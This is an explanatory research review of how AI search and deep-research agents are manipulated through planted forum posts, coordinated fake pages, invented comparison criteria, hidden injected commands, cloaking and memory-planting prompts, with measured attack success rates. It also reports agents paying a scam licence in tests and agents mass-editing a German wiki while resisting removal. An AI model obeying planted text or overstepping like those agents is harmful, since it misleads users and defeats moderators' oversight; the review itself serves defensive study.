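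404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* says the finding applies to the agents that power tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers did not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's products because they couldn't intercept searches on the companies' servers and considered it unethical to publish false content on the live web. Instead, they only sent the 176 questions to both companies' deep-research agents and looked at the pages cited in the reports.

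The two products differed widely. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157), or between three and four per report. Gemini cited 102 of these pages for more than one question in a cluster, and such pages appeared in all 11 clusters. The most frequent was a YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity, which Gemini cited for 19 of 22 questions, a recurrence of 86%. The Comcast cluster has 33 questions, and the total of 22 probably leaves out the 11 that began as a request for a phone number. Across all 33, the video's recurrence is 58%.

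OpenAI Deep Research cited user-generated pages three times among 748 citations (0.4%), and never the same one twice within a cluster. It relied on established media, government sites and companies' own product pages. The researchers think the agent probably filters sources by quality. It may still use forums without citing them, for example by taking an idea from a thread and citing something else. But an attacker who can only write on Reddit would have much less opportunity to influence its answers than Gemini's.

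### Evidence that sources change from run to run

An experiment on a later version of Google's agent seems to contradict the Cornell finding. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. They compared the reports by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median was just over 0.01 for cited addresses and 0.12 for the organisations, products and other names in the reports.

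With a median of 79 different addresses per report, a similarity of 0.01 means that a typical pair shared about two. If the sources change this much when the wording stays the same, most pages can't be reliable targets, but an attacker needs only one page that recurs. If ten reports of 79 addresses each all cited the same thread and had nothing else in common, any two would have a similarity of 1/157, or about 0.006, even though the thread's recurrence is 1. Pykälä and Kaski did not report how often each address appeared, so their results don't show whether such a thread existed.

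Overlap also depends on the subject. A broad cybersecurity prompt can draw on thousands of reports and news articles, while relatively few pages explain how to cancel one company's internet service. Pykälä and Kaski found a similar pattern among the names in the reports. Hacker groups and countries recurred more often than security products, which are more numerous. Overlap seems to depend at least as much on how many good pages exist for a question as on the agents themselves, so the Cornell researchers go too far in calling it a structural property of deep-research agents.

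Sites recur in citations more reliably than individual pages. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put product, technical, news and opinion questions to ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and several Chinese ones. The services made 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Each service's 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, but any two services' top-20 lists typically shared only six or seven sites. Chinese and English services drew on largely separate parts of the web. A campaign on one popular site could therefore reach many users of one service but few users of another.

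A frequently cited site may still let new users publish easily. Liu and colleagues tested what a new user needs to do to publish on 22 platforms connected with frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, opening an account and posting were both easy or moderately difficult. On 18 of the 22, a post appeared within minutes or with no visible delay for review.

### A test on the live web

The same study includes the kind of live test that the Cornell researchers avoided. Liu and colleagues invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted about it from ordinary accounts. They put distinctive names, phrases or numbers in the posts so they could recognise the content in later answers. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days, some within 24 hours and others after more than five days. In the strongest case, the distinctive details appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

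The choice of site had a large effect. On matched topics with little competition, articles on frequently cited platforms appeared in answers sooner than articles elsewhere. The best result on a rarely cited platform took 20 posts, and a self-hosted site had not been cited after a week and 40 posts. Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking shows that content on a personal website can sometimes appear in answers, at least when nobody else has written about the subject.

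An invented concept is the easiest case, because no other page discusses it and a search service has nothing better to cite. The Cornell products, by contrast, had to compete with real dating apps and restaurants. Liu and colleagues do not claim that such posts can reliably change arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They also published new posts, whereas the Cornell attack adds to pages that agents already find. No experiment described here has tested an altered high-recurrence page on a live commercial service. The live results do show that ordinary public posts can get from a forum into commercial answers within days, which removes one doubt about the simulations.

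Liu and colleagues also found that people sell this as a service. For $14, a vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour. A single purchase can't show how often such campaigns work.

### How communities have responded

Reddit attracts this kind of marketing because chatbots rely on it. OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, have deals to use content from Reddit's forums, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), and Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most. Volunteers moderate most of its communities, so they do much of the work of keeping planted text out of agents' answers. Triedman told 404 Media that the models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies".

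The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy in late May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). In the announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they blamed a surge of interest in peptides, a flood of AI-written text, and companies that were using the community to influence AI search engines. TechSpot reported that members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

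One moderator later described a suspected case to 404 Media. Someone posted screenshots from a peptide-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol, then edited the post to add a link to the app after other users had replied. The moderator believed that the app's makers were behind the thread and deleted it. The Cornell attack also adds its promotion after a thread has attracted attention.

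That timing limits the new rule, which prevents vendors from starting new threads about peptides but doesn't remove old ones. An old thread that already ranks well is the most useful to an attacker if it still accepts comments or edits. Weekly threads may also help, because a general discussion thread probably matches a specific question less closely than a thread devoted to it. Nobody has measured either effect.

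Stricter rules also burden honest members, because a short planted recommendation may look exactly like a sincere one. The accounts behind suspicious posts often have ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom companies pay. A moderator quoted by TechSpot said that spotting such accounts had come to depend on pattern recognition, and worried about punishing people who meant no harm. Zhang told 404 Media that people recommend restaurants on forums all the time, and that a moderator can't forbid a comment just because it might mislead a language model.

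Reddit has also acted sitewide. It told 404 Media that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a person runs them. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. Those figures cover all spam and vote manipulation, so they don't measure how much marketing aimed at chatbots gets through.

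The Cornell researchers did not measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation, and that time can vary widely. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022. Search engines may never index a comment that a moderator removes within an hour. But if removal takes a month, every agent that retrieves the thread in the meantime can repeat the claim, and some will put it in reports that remain after the comment is gone.

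## Several sources that agree on a false claim

An agent that reads a planted forum comment usually reads other pages too, and if none of them supports the comment, the agent has reason to doubt it. Experiments show that comparing sources makes agents safer, but how much safer depends on how long the agent keeps searching and whether the attacker also controls what it finds next.

### One unreliable page among real results

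*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on search results that contained a single unreliable page. Each of the 300 cases pairs an ordinary user request with one such page, which the researchers added to the real Google results for that request, normally alongside five real pages. The cases are split equally among five risks: misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and injected commands. A language model wrote the pages without being asked to make them persuasive. If an agent searched more than once, the unreliable page appeared only in the first results, so later searches could turn up better evidence.

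Among 17 models, attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a rate of 90.5%. The same model did better in systems that searched more.

| How GPT-4.1-mini searched | All cases | Injected commands | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's own words | 90.5% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Up to three searches of its own | 77.8% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Deep-research system, up to three rounds | 57.4% | 9.4% | 77.2% |

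The deep-research system stopped most injected commands but still passed on more than three-quarters of the false claims. This may be because a system that condenses a page into notes records false claims as facts, but the commands no longer work.

A further test separated the effect of the number of searches from that of the system's design. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide for itself when to stop, the attack's success rate stayed at about 74% whether the limit was three searches or nine. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use every search, the rate was 50% with three searches and 37% with nine. Extra searches help, but the model rarely chose to make them, much like the Salesforce agents that stopped looking after they found a planted document. The test also favors extra searching, because every search after the first returned only real results.

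The answers gave users little warning. Another model rated how helpful the answers appeared, and those from agents with up to three searches averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page in the search results and 91.4 without it.

The 90.5% figure would be lower for a random sample of bad pages. Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the page had already misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They also dated the false information after the models' training, so the models couldn't check it from memory. Stronger models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.6% when it could search up to three times.

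SearchGEO (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 308 cases each and found rates from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yet Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of the three models in the *Lazy Grounding* tests on BrowseComp-Plus, where the distracting documents were true. Resistance to one kind of misleading page may therefore not carry over to another.

### Agreement without independence

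An attacker can also try to influence the follow-up searches that would reduce a planted page's effect. *Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), as described by Luo and colleagues, found that newer agents often reduce the effect of a single planted page by following up and checking other sources. The attack was much more successful when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and coordinate the entries across the whole task. Luo and colleagues conclude that the number of entries an attacker can add per round matters more than the total. In their scheme, only a C3 attacker, who controls places in the search results, can reliably add one in every round.

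Coordinated pages are persuasive because agreement is normally good evidence. Suppose a favorable review is three times as likely to appear for a good product as for a bad one. Four independent favorable reviews multiply the odds that the product is good by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If one honest reviewer posts the same opinion on four sites, the odds rise only by a factor of 3. If the seller wrote all four reviews, the odds should hardly change. An agent that counts pages without checking who wrote them can't distinguish these cases.

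In tests of product advice, Bi and colleagues varied how well supported a false claim looked. They kept the invented brand, the claim and the number of planted pages the same, and changed only the presentation. At the first level, most pages were personal or community posts that stated the claim without support. At the second, the claim appeared in more natural settings, such as buying guides and reviews. At the third, apparent ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback seemed to confirm it.

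Another model scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it recognised that the evidence was unreliable. The average fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third, a decline that Bi and colleagues call the corroboration trap. The fabricated support had a smaller effect on recommendations. Averaged across the ten agents, the share of exposed runs that recommended the invented brand rose from about 43% at the first level to 48% at the second and 51% at the third. The share rose most for Claude Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for Kimi-K3 and MiniMax-M3.

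The experiment does not measure what happens when more pages agree. Each invented brand had five planted pages on average at every level, so several pages made the same claim even at the first level. The third level also used more official-looking pages, which may have persuaded agents whether or not the sources seemed to confirm each other.

Bi and colleagues also conclude that checking rarely leads agents to correct themselves. When agents were told to be cautious, the share of exposed runs in which they obtained new, independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at all three levels, but false recommendations rose from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third.

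However, the study's own figures suggest a different problem, that agents seldom look for independent evidence, even though they often correct themselves when they find it. In 23 of the runs with cautious instructions, the agent visibly accepted the brand and only afterwards found independent evidence. In 17 of those 23, it dropped the brand from its final recommendation, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

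### A false narrative in the research plan

False agreement can also affect which questions an agent asks. A deep-research agent often reads some search results before dividing a broad question into smaller ones. In an example from *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents support the false claim that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and a rival approach, sonofusion, is becoming dominant. The agent adds sonofusion to its research plan, and its searches on that subject return more of the planted documents.

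The researchers tested this on 25 questions with gpt-researcher, an open-source deep-research system, running on OpenAI models. They planted up to five documents per question, each building on the others' conclusions. In the main test, the documents had to outrank real web pages to reach the model that wrote the report.

A long report is seldom simply right or wrong, so Pan and colleagues measured how much of it repeated the false narrative. They extracted 30 claims from each report, and a model judged which ones matched the planted documents. Each claim also received a weight according to its type, from 4 for a plain fact to 7 for a causal explanation and 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. The contamination score is then:

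contamination = (total weight of matching claims) / (total weight of all 30 claims)

With five planted documents, an average of 26.4% of a report's weighted content matched the false narrative. The share was highest for forecasts of future trends, at 35.1%, and lowest for comparisons of methods, at 14.2%. A comparison makes the agent look at each option separately, which may make it harder for one narrative to dominate the report.

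On a subset of ten questions, the researchers compared these documents with a version that argued for the false claims but had no links between documents. Linking them raised the score from 27.9% to 38.5%. The success rate for framing claims, which affect how a report presents the subject, rose from 28% to 50%, while the rate for factual claims stayed at about 38%. The size of the overall increase depends partly on the weights, which Pan and colleagues chose without testing how strongly each type of claim influences readers.

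Pan and colleagues tested whether the altered plan or the extra documents caused the damage. They saved the research plans from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reused each plan with either one or five planted documents available to the searches.

| Source of the research plan | One document in the searches | Five documents in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
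| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the plan from the one-document run, adding four more planted documents made no difference, presumably because the agent's smaller questions rarely led to them. The plan from the five-document run raised contamination even when the searches could find only one planted document. Using that plan with five documents closely matches the main experiment but gave 29.5% instead of 26.4%, so differences of about three points may be chance, but the gap between the two plans is much larger.

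With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% however many levels of follow-up research the agent did, so more research did not remove the false narrative. But with more levels, the false material appeared less often as an obvious slant and more often as apparent fact, which a reader is less likely to notice. Pan and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound for the open web, because their simulated search ignored site reputation, page age and signs of spam.

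### An invented criterion

An attacker can also change how an agent compares things without telling it what to conclude. Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding. In their experiment, the planted pages introduced an invented criterion for comparing products, and some reported that the attacker's product did well on it. The pages contained no instructions and never claimed that the product was the best overall.

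The researchers built a closed collection of web pages about 20 categories of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes. Each category had five invented products with fixed scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three criteria and was the correct recommendation, while the attacker promoted the product that ranked third. Because the products were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory. For each category, a language model wrote 18 ordinary pages that matched the scores, including reviews, buying guides and forum threads. In a second version of the collection, the category in question had only six ordinary pages, as an obscure subject might on the real web.

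The agent began with three searches, read the results and wrote follow-up queries, for three rounds in total. It then wrote a short report that ranked the products and named a top choice. Luo and colleagues compared agenda seeding with two familiar attacks, each limited to three planted pages. The first used pages that were optimised to influence AI answers and called the attacker's product the best. The second added a command to AI assistants to the same pages. The attacker did not know the agent's queries in any of these tests.

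The full study has 3,520 runs, including variations and tests of defences. The main comparison uses 800 of them, 100 for each attack in each version of the collection.

| Planted pages | Attacker's product chosen, 18 ordinary pages | Attacker's product chosen, 6 ordinary pages | Correct product chosen, 18 / 6 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Optimised promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% / 93% |
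| Promotion with a command | 5% | 1% | 94% / 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% / 64% |

The promotional pages failed to persuade the agents, even though the agents read at least one in every run and cited one in almost every report. The agents compared them with the ordinary pages, which contradicted them, and sided with the ordinary pages, as they should.

The tests differed in two ways that may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the high rates that Bi and colleagues measured for invented brands. Bi and colleagues counted any positive recommendation, while Luo and colleagues counted only the top choice. The attacker's product in the Luo experiment also had honest reviews that showed its weaknesses, whereas no real page covered the invented brands.

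### Why a new criterion changes the result

A simple calculation shows how a new criterion can get around honest reviews. Suppose an agent rates each product by its average score on the criteria the agent considers. Product A scores 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10 on four criteria, while product B scores 7 on all of them. A wins, 8 to 7. A page that calls B the best overall doesn't change these scores, and honest reviews contradict it.

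If planted pages persuade the agent to consider a fifth criterion, on which they give A 3 and B 10, the averages become:

A = (9 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 3) / 5 = 7.0

B = (7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 10) / 5 = 7.6

B now wins, although the honest scores haven't changed. No honest page contradicts the fifth score, because none mentions the criterion. An agent that accepts the majority view on each point will accept this score, because every source that covers the criterion agrees. Language models don't necessarily calculate averages when they write a recommendation, but they have to decide which considerations matter, and they can make the same mistake.

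The new criterion also affects later searches. An agent that finds an unfamiliar criterion has a good reason to look it up. Only the planted pages use the term, so a search for it leads back to the attacker's material, which the agent may then treat as confirmation from other sources. In one run about portable power stations, Kimi-K3 read about the invented criterion in its first round of searches, searched for it by name in the second and found a planted test report. It then ranked the attacker's product first, even though that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

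Agents searched for the invented criterion in 72% of runs on the fuller collection and 88% on the smaller one, but they did not always need these searches to find the pages that discussed it in detail. On the smaller collection, they found those pages in the first round in 82% of runs, using general queries about the product. On the fuller collection, they found them in the first round in 40% of runs and through follow-up queries in 53%.

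Two more tests suggest that the later searches strengthen the attack but are not essential. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one round of searching on the fuller collection, the attack's success rate against Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. When they removed the page that introduced the criterion and left the other two, the rate fell from 12.5% to 10.0% on the fuller collection and from 27.5% to 18.8% on the smaller one. None of these drops was statistically significant.

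Pan and colleagues found a much stronger effect from the research plan. One likely reason is that their planted documents competed with real web results on broad subjects, while the pages in the Luo experiment had little competition. On the open web, a general query is less likely to return a page about an obscure criterion, so an attacker may depend more on getting the agent to search for that criterion.

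### Models that mention the criterion but don't rely on it

Almost all the reports mentioned the criterion, but the three models used it differently. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 22.5% of runs on the fuller collection and 47.5% on the smaller one, and Kimi-K3 chose it in 30% on both. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose it in only 2.5% and 7.5%, respectively, although it mentioned the criterion in every report. It seems to have treated the criterion as one more detail rather than a reason to change the ranking.

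A report that makes the right recommendation may still mislead a user. If it presents an invented measure as a real consideration, a user who cares about that measure might choose the attacker's product anyway. The success rates count only the agent's top choice, so they leave out this harm.

Luo and colleagues tested all three models with thinking mode, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, switched off. This may have made the agents easier to mislead. When Bi and colleagues turned on such reasoning in their tests, false recommendations fell from 48% to 38% for Kimi-K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. These results suggest that the rates for agenda seeding could be lower in products that use reasoning, though they don't show how well it would protect against an invented criterion. Verification prompts and provenance tagging reduced the effect of agenda seeding but did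 not eliminate it.

The collection was tiny compared with the web, one model wrote all of its pages, and BM25 ranked them instead of a commercial search engine. The result shows that agenda seeding can work, but the 16% and 28% rates apply only to this sandbox. The experiment covers only product recommendations. An attacker has no criteria to add to a question about the year a company was founded, but can add them to a question about the best treatment, supplier or policy, because an agent has to decide what "best" means before it can compare the evidence.

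## What has been found on the live web

In most poisoning experiments, including the one by Luo and colleagues, the researchers write the planted pages themselves. Such tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. Other researchers have searched the live web for text aimed at AI agents. Their results are easy to misread because there are four different things to count: text that someone has published, text that reaches an agent, agents that it affects, and harm to users. Most published figures cover only the first. For example, a restaurant's page might contain a hidden command to recommend the restaurant. The agent's software may discard the hidden text before the model reads the page, or the model may ignore it. Even if the command does bias the recommendation, a user who follows it may still have a good meal.

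### Commands found in web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed count. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then checked the matches, some of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 commands on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). More than half of the matches were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

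The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue servers connected to the internet, including servers that no other site links to. This raised the total to 15,387 commands on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection gives a fuller picture of what the commands are for, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because these searches returned only records that contained a suspicious phrase.

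| Purpose of the command | Commands | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make automated visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one command can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but their host counts suggest that much of it is self-defence. They found disruptive commands on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and protective ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts carry both. A site owner who tells AI scrapers to output random numbers is probably trying to keep the site's text out of someone else's dataset.

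About a tenth of the commands are for promotion, the purpose closest to knowledge base poisoning. That share depends on a few sites. It includes 542 commands for the agent to cite the page as an authority, all on two hosts.

Site operators wrote about 81% of the commands in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% came from material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% came from comments on forums, blogs and social media. Planted forum comments could still be common, because a comment that simply praises a product contains none of the 3,963 phrases, and the search would have missed it along with every other false claim that gives no order. It would also have missed most commands in other languages and any in images or on pages behind a login. According to Khodayari and colleagues, *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks,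 describes disguised commands and commands that change, which a search for fixed phrases can easily miss. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of commands, and it doesn't measure how much false information there is.

People rarely see these commands. About 70% are in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers (information that a server sends ahead of a page) and comments in a page's code. The rest are in the page itself. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 commands hidden by methods such as matching the text to the background color, and 236 that a visitor could see. Another 1,583 no longer appeared.

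Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a command then. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of all commands last a year, because a search on a single day is more likely to find long-lived commands than short-lived ones. The 1,583 commands that had gone by January were about a third of those in the pages themselves, though some may only have seemed to be gone because the site showed the researchers' automated browser a different page.

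### A rising trend of unknown size

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, April 2026) describes a similar search, also of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks that change an assistant's tone, guidance on how to summarise a page, promotion, and attempts to keep agents away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of commands aimed to steal data, and others to delete files on the user's computer.

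Both studies found mostly crude attempts, and Google thought many came from site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it didn't publish the number of cases. The closest categories in the data from Khodayari and colleagues, attempts to extract secrets and to run harmful commands, contain 170 cases in total. A 32% rise from that level would add about 54 cases across the entire searched web.

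### What sites serve to agents

A command on a website may never reach the model. More than half of the commands that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which an agent doesn't get if it receives only the page's text.

Archives can also miss text that agents receive. A site can show an agent a page that human visitors never see, a practice called cloaking, while an archive stores only one version. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026) compared the versions directly by requesting pages from 4,705 of the most popular sites, both as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the name ChatGPT gives when it opens a page for a user. They requested each page three times as Chrome to measure how much it changed by itself, for example because of rotating headlines.

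About 74% of the sites served the same page to both visitors, 21% refused the one claiming to be ChatGPT, and about 5% gave it a different page. The 5% doesn't measure deception, because many of the altered pages were shorter or simpler versions served to any visitor that didn't look like a browser. A made-up research bot also received altered pages, on 2.9% of sites.

Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. Two served documentation for coding agents, and a third served an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served AI visitors a bank's sponsored text on all three pages the researchers sampled. This behaviour matches public reports from 2026 about Time magazine. An agent that summarises such a page could present an advertisement as journalism.

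The number of sites that cloak text for agents may be higher. A site can check whether a visitor claiming to be ChatGPT comes from one of OpenAI's published IP addresses, and show the altered page only if it does. Chen and colleagues could not send requests from those addresses. They could test only one company's agent, Anthropic's, which they asked to open 326 pages. The four cases they found were also on popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injected commands are more common on less popular ones.

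Refusals affect far more sites and could help an attacker indirectly, because an agent that can't open a reliable page has less evidence to weigh against a planted one. Nobody has measured this effect. It would be smaller for the large AI companies' agents than the 21% suggests, because Anthropic's real agent received 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation of it was refused.

Sites that try to steer agents mostly do so openly. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page in the same study, 17% publish a file called llms.txt, which describes a site for language models. About 70 sites use the file to tell models how to describe them, which of their pages to prefer over other sources, or which of their products to recommend. Chen and colleagues tested 66 of these instructions on six open models by asking questions with and without the instruction. Including it raised the share of answers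 that followed it by about seven percentage points. Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted made them less compliant overall but barely changed the seven-point difference. The researchers gave the file to the models directly, so the test doesn't measure how often agents read it on their own.

### How models respond to real commands

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the commands they found. They took 100 of the commands, each in its original web page, and gave 13 models the pages to summarise in each of four page formats. The models followed the command in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did so most often, in 8% of runs. In six runs, the model identified the command as an attack but still followed it.

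Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's HTML code and 0.2% for the server's full response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to the clues that code gives about hidden text. Part of the difference arose because the HTML and the full response were too long for some models, which failed to produce a usable summary in 20% to 26% of runs. The fourth format, a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, rarely caused such failures but also had a rate of 1.1%. This result is better evidence that structure helps, although a snapshot may also leave out some of the hidden text.

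These figures allow a rough estimate of how often injected commands would affect a deep-research agent's reports. Suppose the agent reads 79 pages per report, the median number of addresses per report in the tests by Pykälä and Kaski. If it chose those pages at random from Common Crawl, it would read a page with an injected command while researching about one report in 1,570. If the model followed 3.9% of those commands, they would affect about one report in 40,000, and many of those reports would contain nonsense rather than a false recommendation.

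However, agents find pages through search engines rather than at random. Commands are rarer on the most popular sites, which should lower the risk for an ordinary question, but a criminal can raise the risk for a particular search by designing a page to rank well for it.

### Two campaigns that targeted agents

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, released by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two such attempts. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a Python library and used many keywords so that it would appear in searches about installing it. The site claimed, in hidden text and in data meant for search engines, that developers had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. An agent able to make payments might believe this and buy the licence as a routine part of its task. Zscaler linked the site to similar ones through ten code repositories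 on GitHub.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment without real money. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler's tests show only what could happen once an agent with access to money reaches the page, though the company calls the results "measurable real-world impact". It does not identify any agent that paid on the live web.

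The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so Zscaler suspects that it came from earlier attacks. Even payments of the right size wouldn't have shown that AI agents sent them, because the page also showed its payment options to human visitors.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to treat it as the official one and rank it first. Zscaler tested which addresses the same 26 models would identify as trustworthy. None chose the fake site when the real one was also in the input. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when the input included other web pages but not the official address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. As in the experiments on planted documents, a false page was most dangerous when the input contained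 no genuine page on the same subject.

### Commands meant to last

The memory campaign that Microsoft reported in February 2026 is the clearest observed attempt to influence assistants over a long period. Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days and found the prompts behind the summary buttons. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to summarize the page and remember the company behind the button. Because the prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, a filter that checks only retrieved web pages wouldn't catch it.

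All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several gave health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the method to free tools that create such links. Their makers advertise the tools as a way to get a site into an AI's memory.

The number of prompts measures the attempts Microsoft found, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft demonstrates a successful attempt with a fictional website, which an assistant then lists among its memories as a trusted source. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who invests the company's reserves in cryptocurrency and goes bankrupt, are hypothetical.

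A saved instruction of this kind affects only one user, but it can influence the answers to many of that user's questions. Someone whose assistant remembers a financial blog as the best source on investing may get biased answers about pensions, shares and mortgages as long as the entry remains. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may extend that trust to its comment section, where anyone can post.

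*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan), from the security company Forcepoint, describes a scenario in which the user doesn't have to click anything. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text naming a fake emergency booking service. It saves the name as a fact, and a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, it recommends the service. This is closer to knowledge base poisoning than the summary buttons are, because the agent picks up the false information while doing ordinary research.

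Forcepoint's case is hypothetical. The accompanying simulation contains no language model. It is a short program that searches the page for phrases its author chose to match the planted text. Faizan describes it as a concept rather than a full attack. TechRadar's August 2026 headline, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts for months*, makes it sound like a finding, although the article calls the scenario a threat model.

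Torres and colleagues' tests of agents' memory in a simulated office provide better evidence for the mechanism. TechRadar also cites MINJA, a laboratory attack that plants false memories by asking an agent ordinary questions. It placed its records in memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time, but a later paper points out that the conditions were idealised. Companies have tried to plant lasting memories in real assistants, and researchers have succeeded in simulations, but the Forcepoint story is not evidence that a web page has planted one in a real user's agent.

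### A false claim that reached users

One group of Reddit users has misled an AI system with false information that contained no command. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a forum community, founded in January 2026 and followed by 46,000 people, whose members post falsehoods for AI systems to absorb. Some of them posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this when people asked whether the president was dead. The summary appears to have been corrected since.

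In this case, a false claim is known to have passed from public posts into the answer that a live service gave its users. The service probably found the posts through search rather than learning them in training, because the supposed death was so recent. It repeated the claim even though the posts included absurd details that few human readers would have believed, and any major news site would have contradicted them. AdNews does not report how long the answer stayed up, how many people saw it, or whether anyone acted on it.

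Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its content is clearly satire. That makes sense for a site whose rules are meant to protect human readers. But an AI summary can repeat the claim without the jokes around it, with no sign that it began as satire.

### Agents that write to wikis

Agents can also corrupt a shared source themselves. In 2026 researchers found thousands of edits on DseWiki, a small German wiki about programming, and attributed them to OpenAI agents. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, puts the total at 15,000 to 18,000 over three months and describes how the agents resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 between May and June. The agents appear to have coordinated with each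 other, and nobody detected them until late August. The moderator was already trying to remove the posts before then, but presumably did not know who had written them.

The edits show how quickly agents can fill a small site with text, perhaps faster than volunteers can remove it. They are not evidence that any other agent retrieved or relied on the text.

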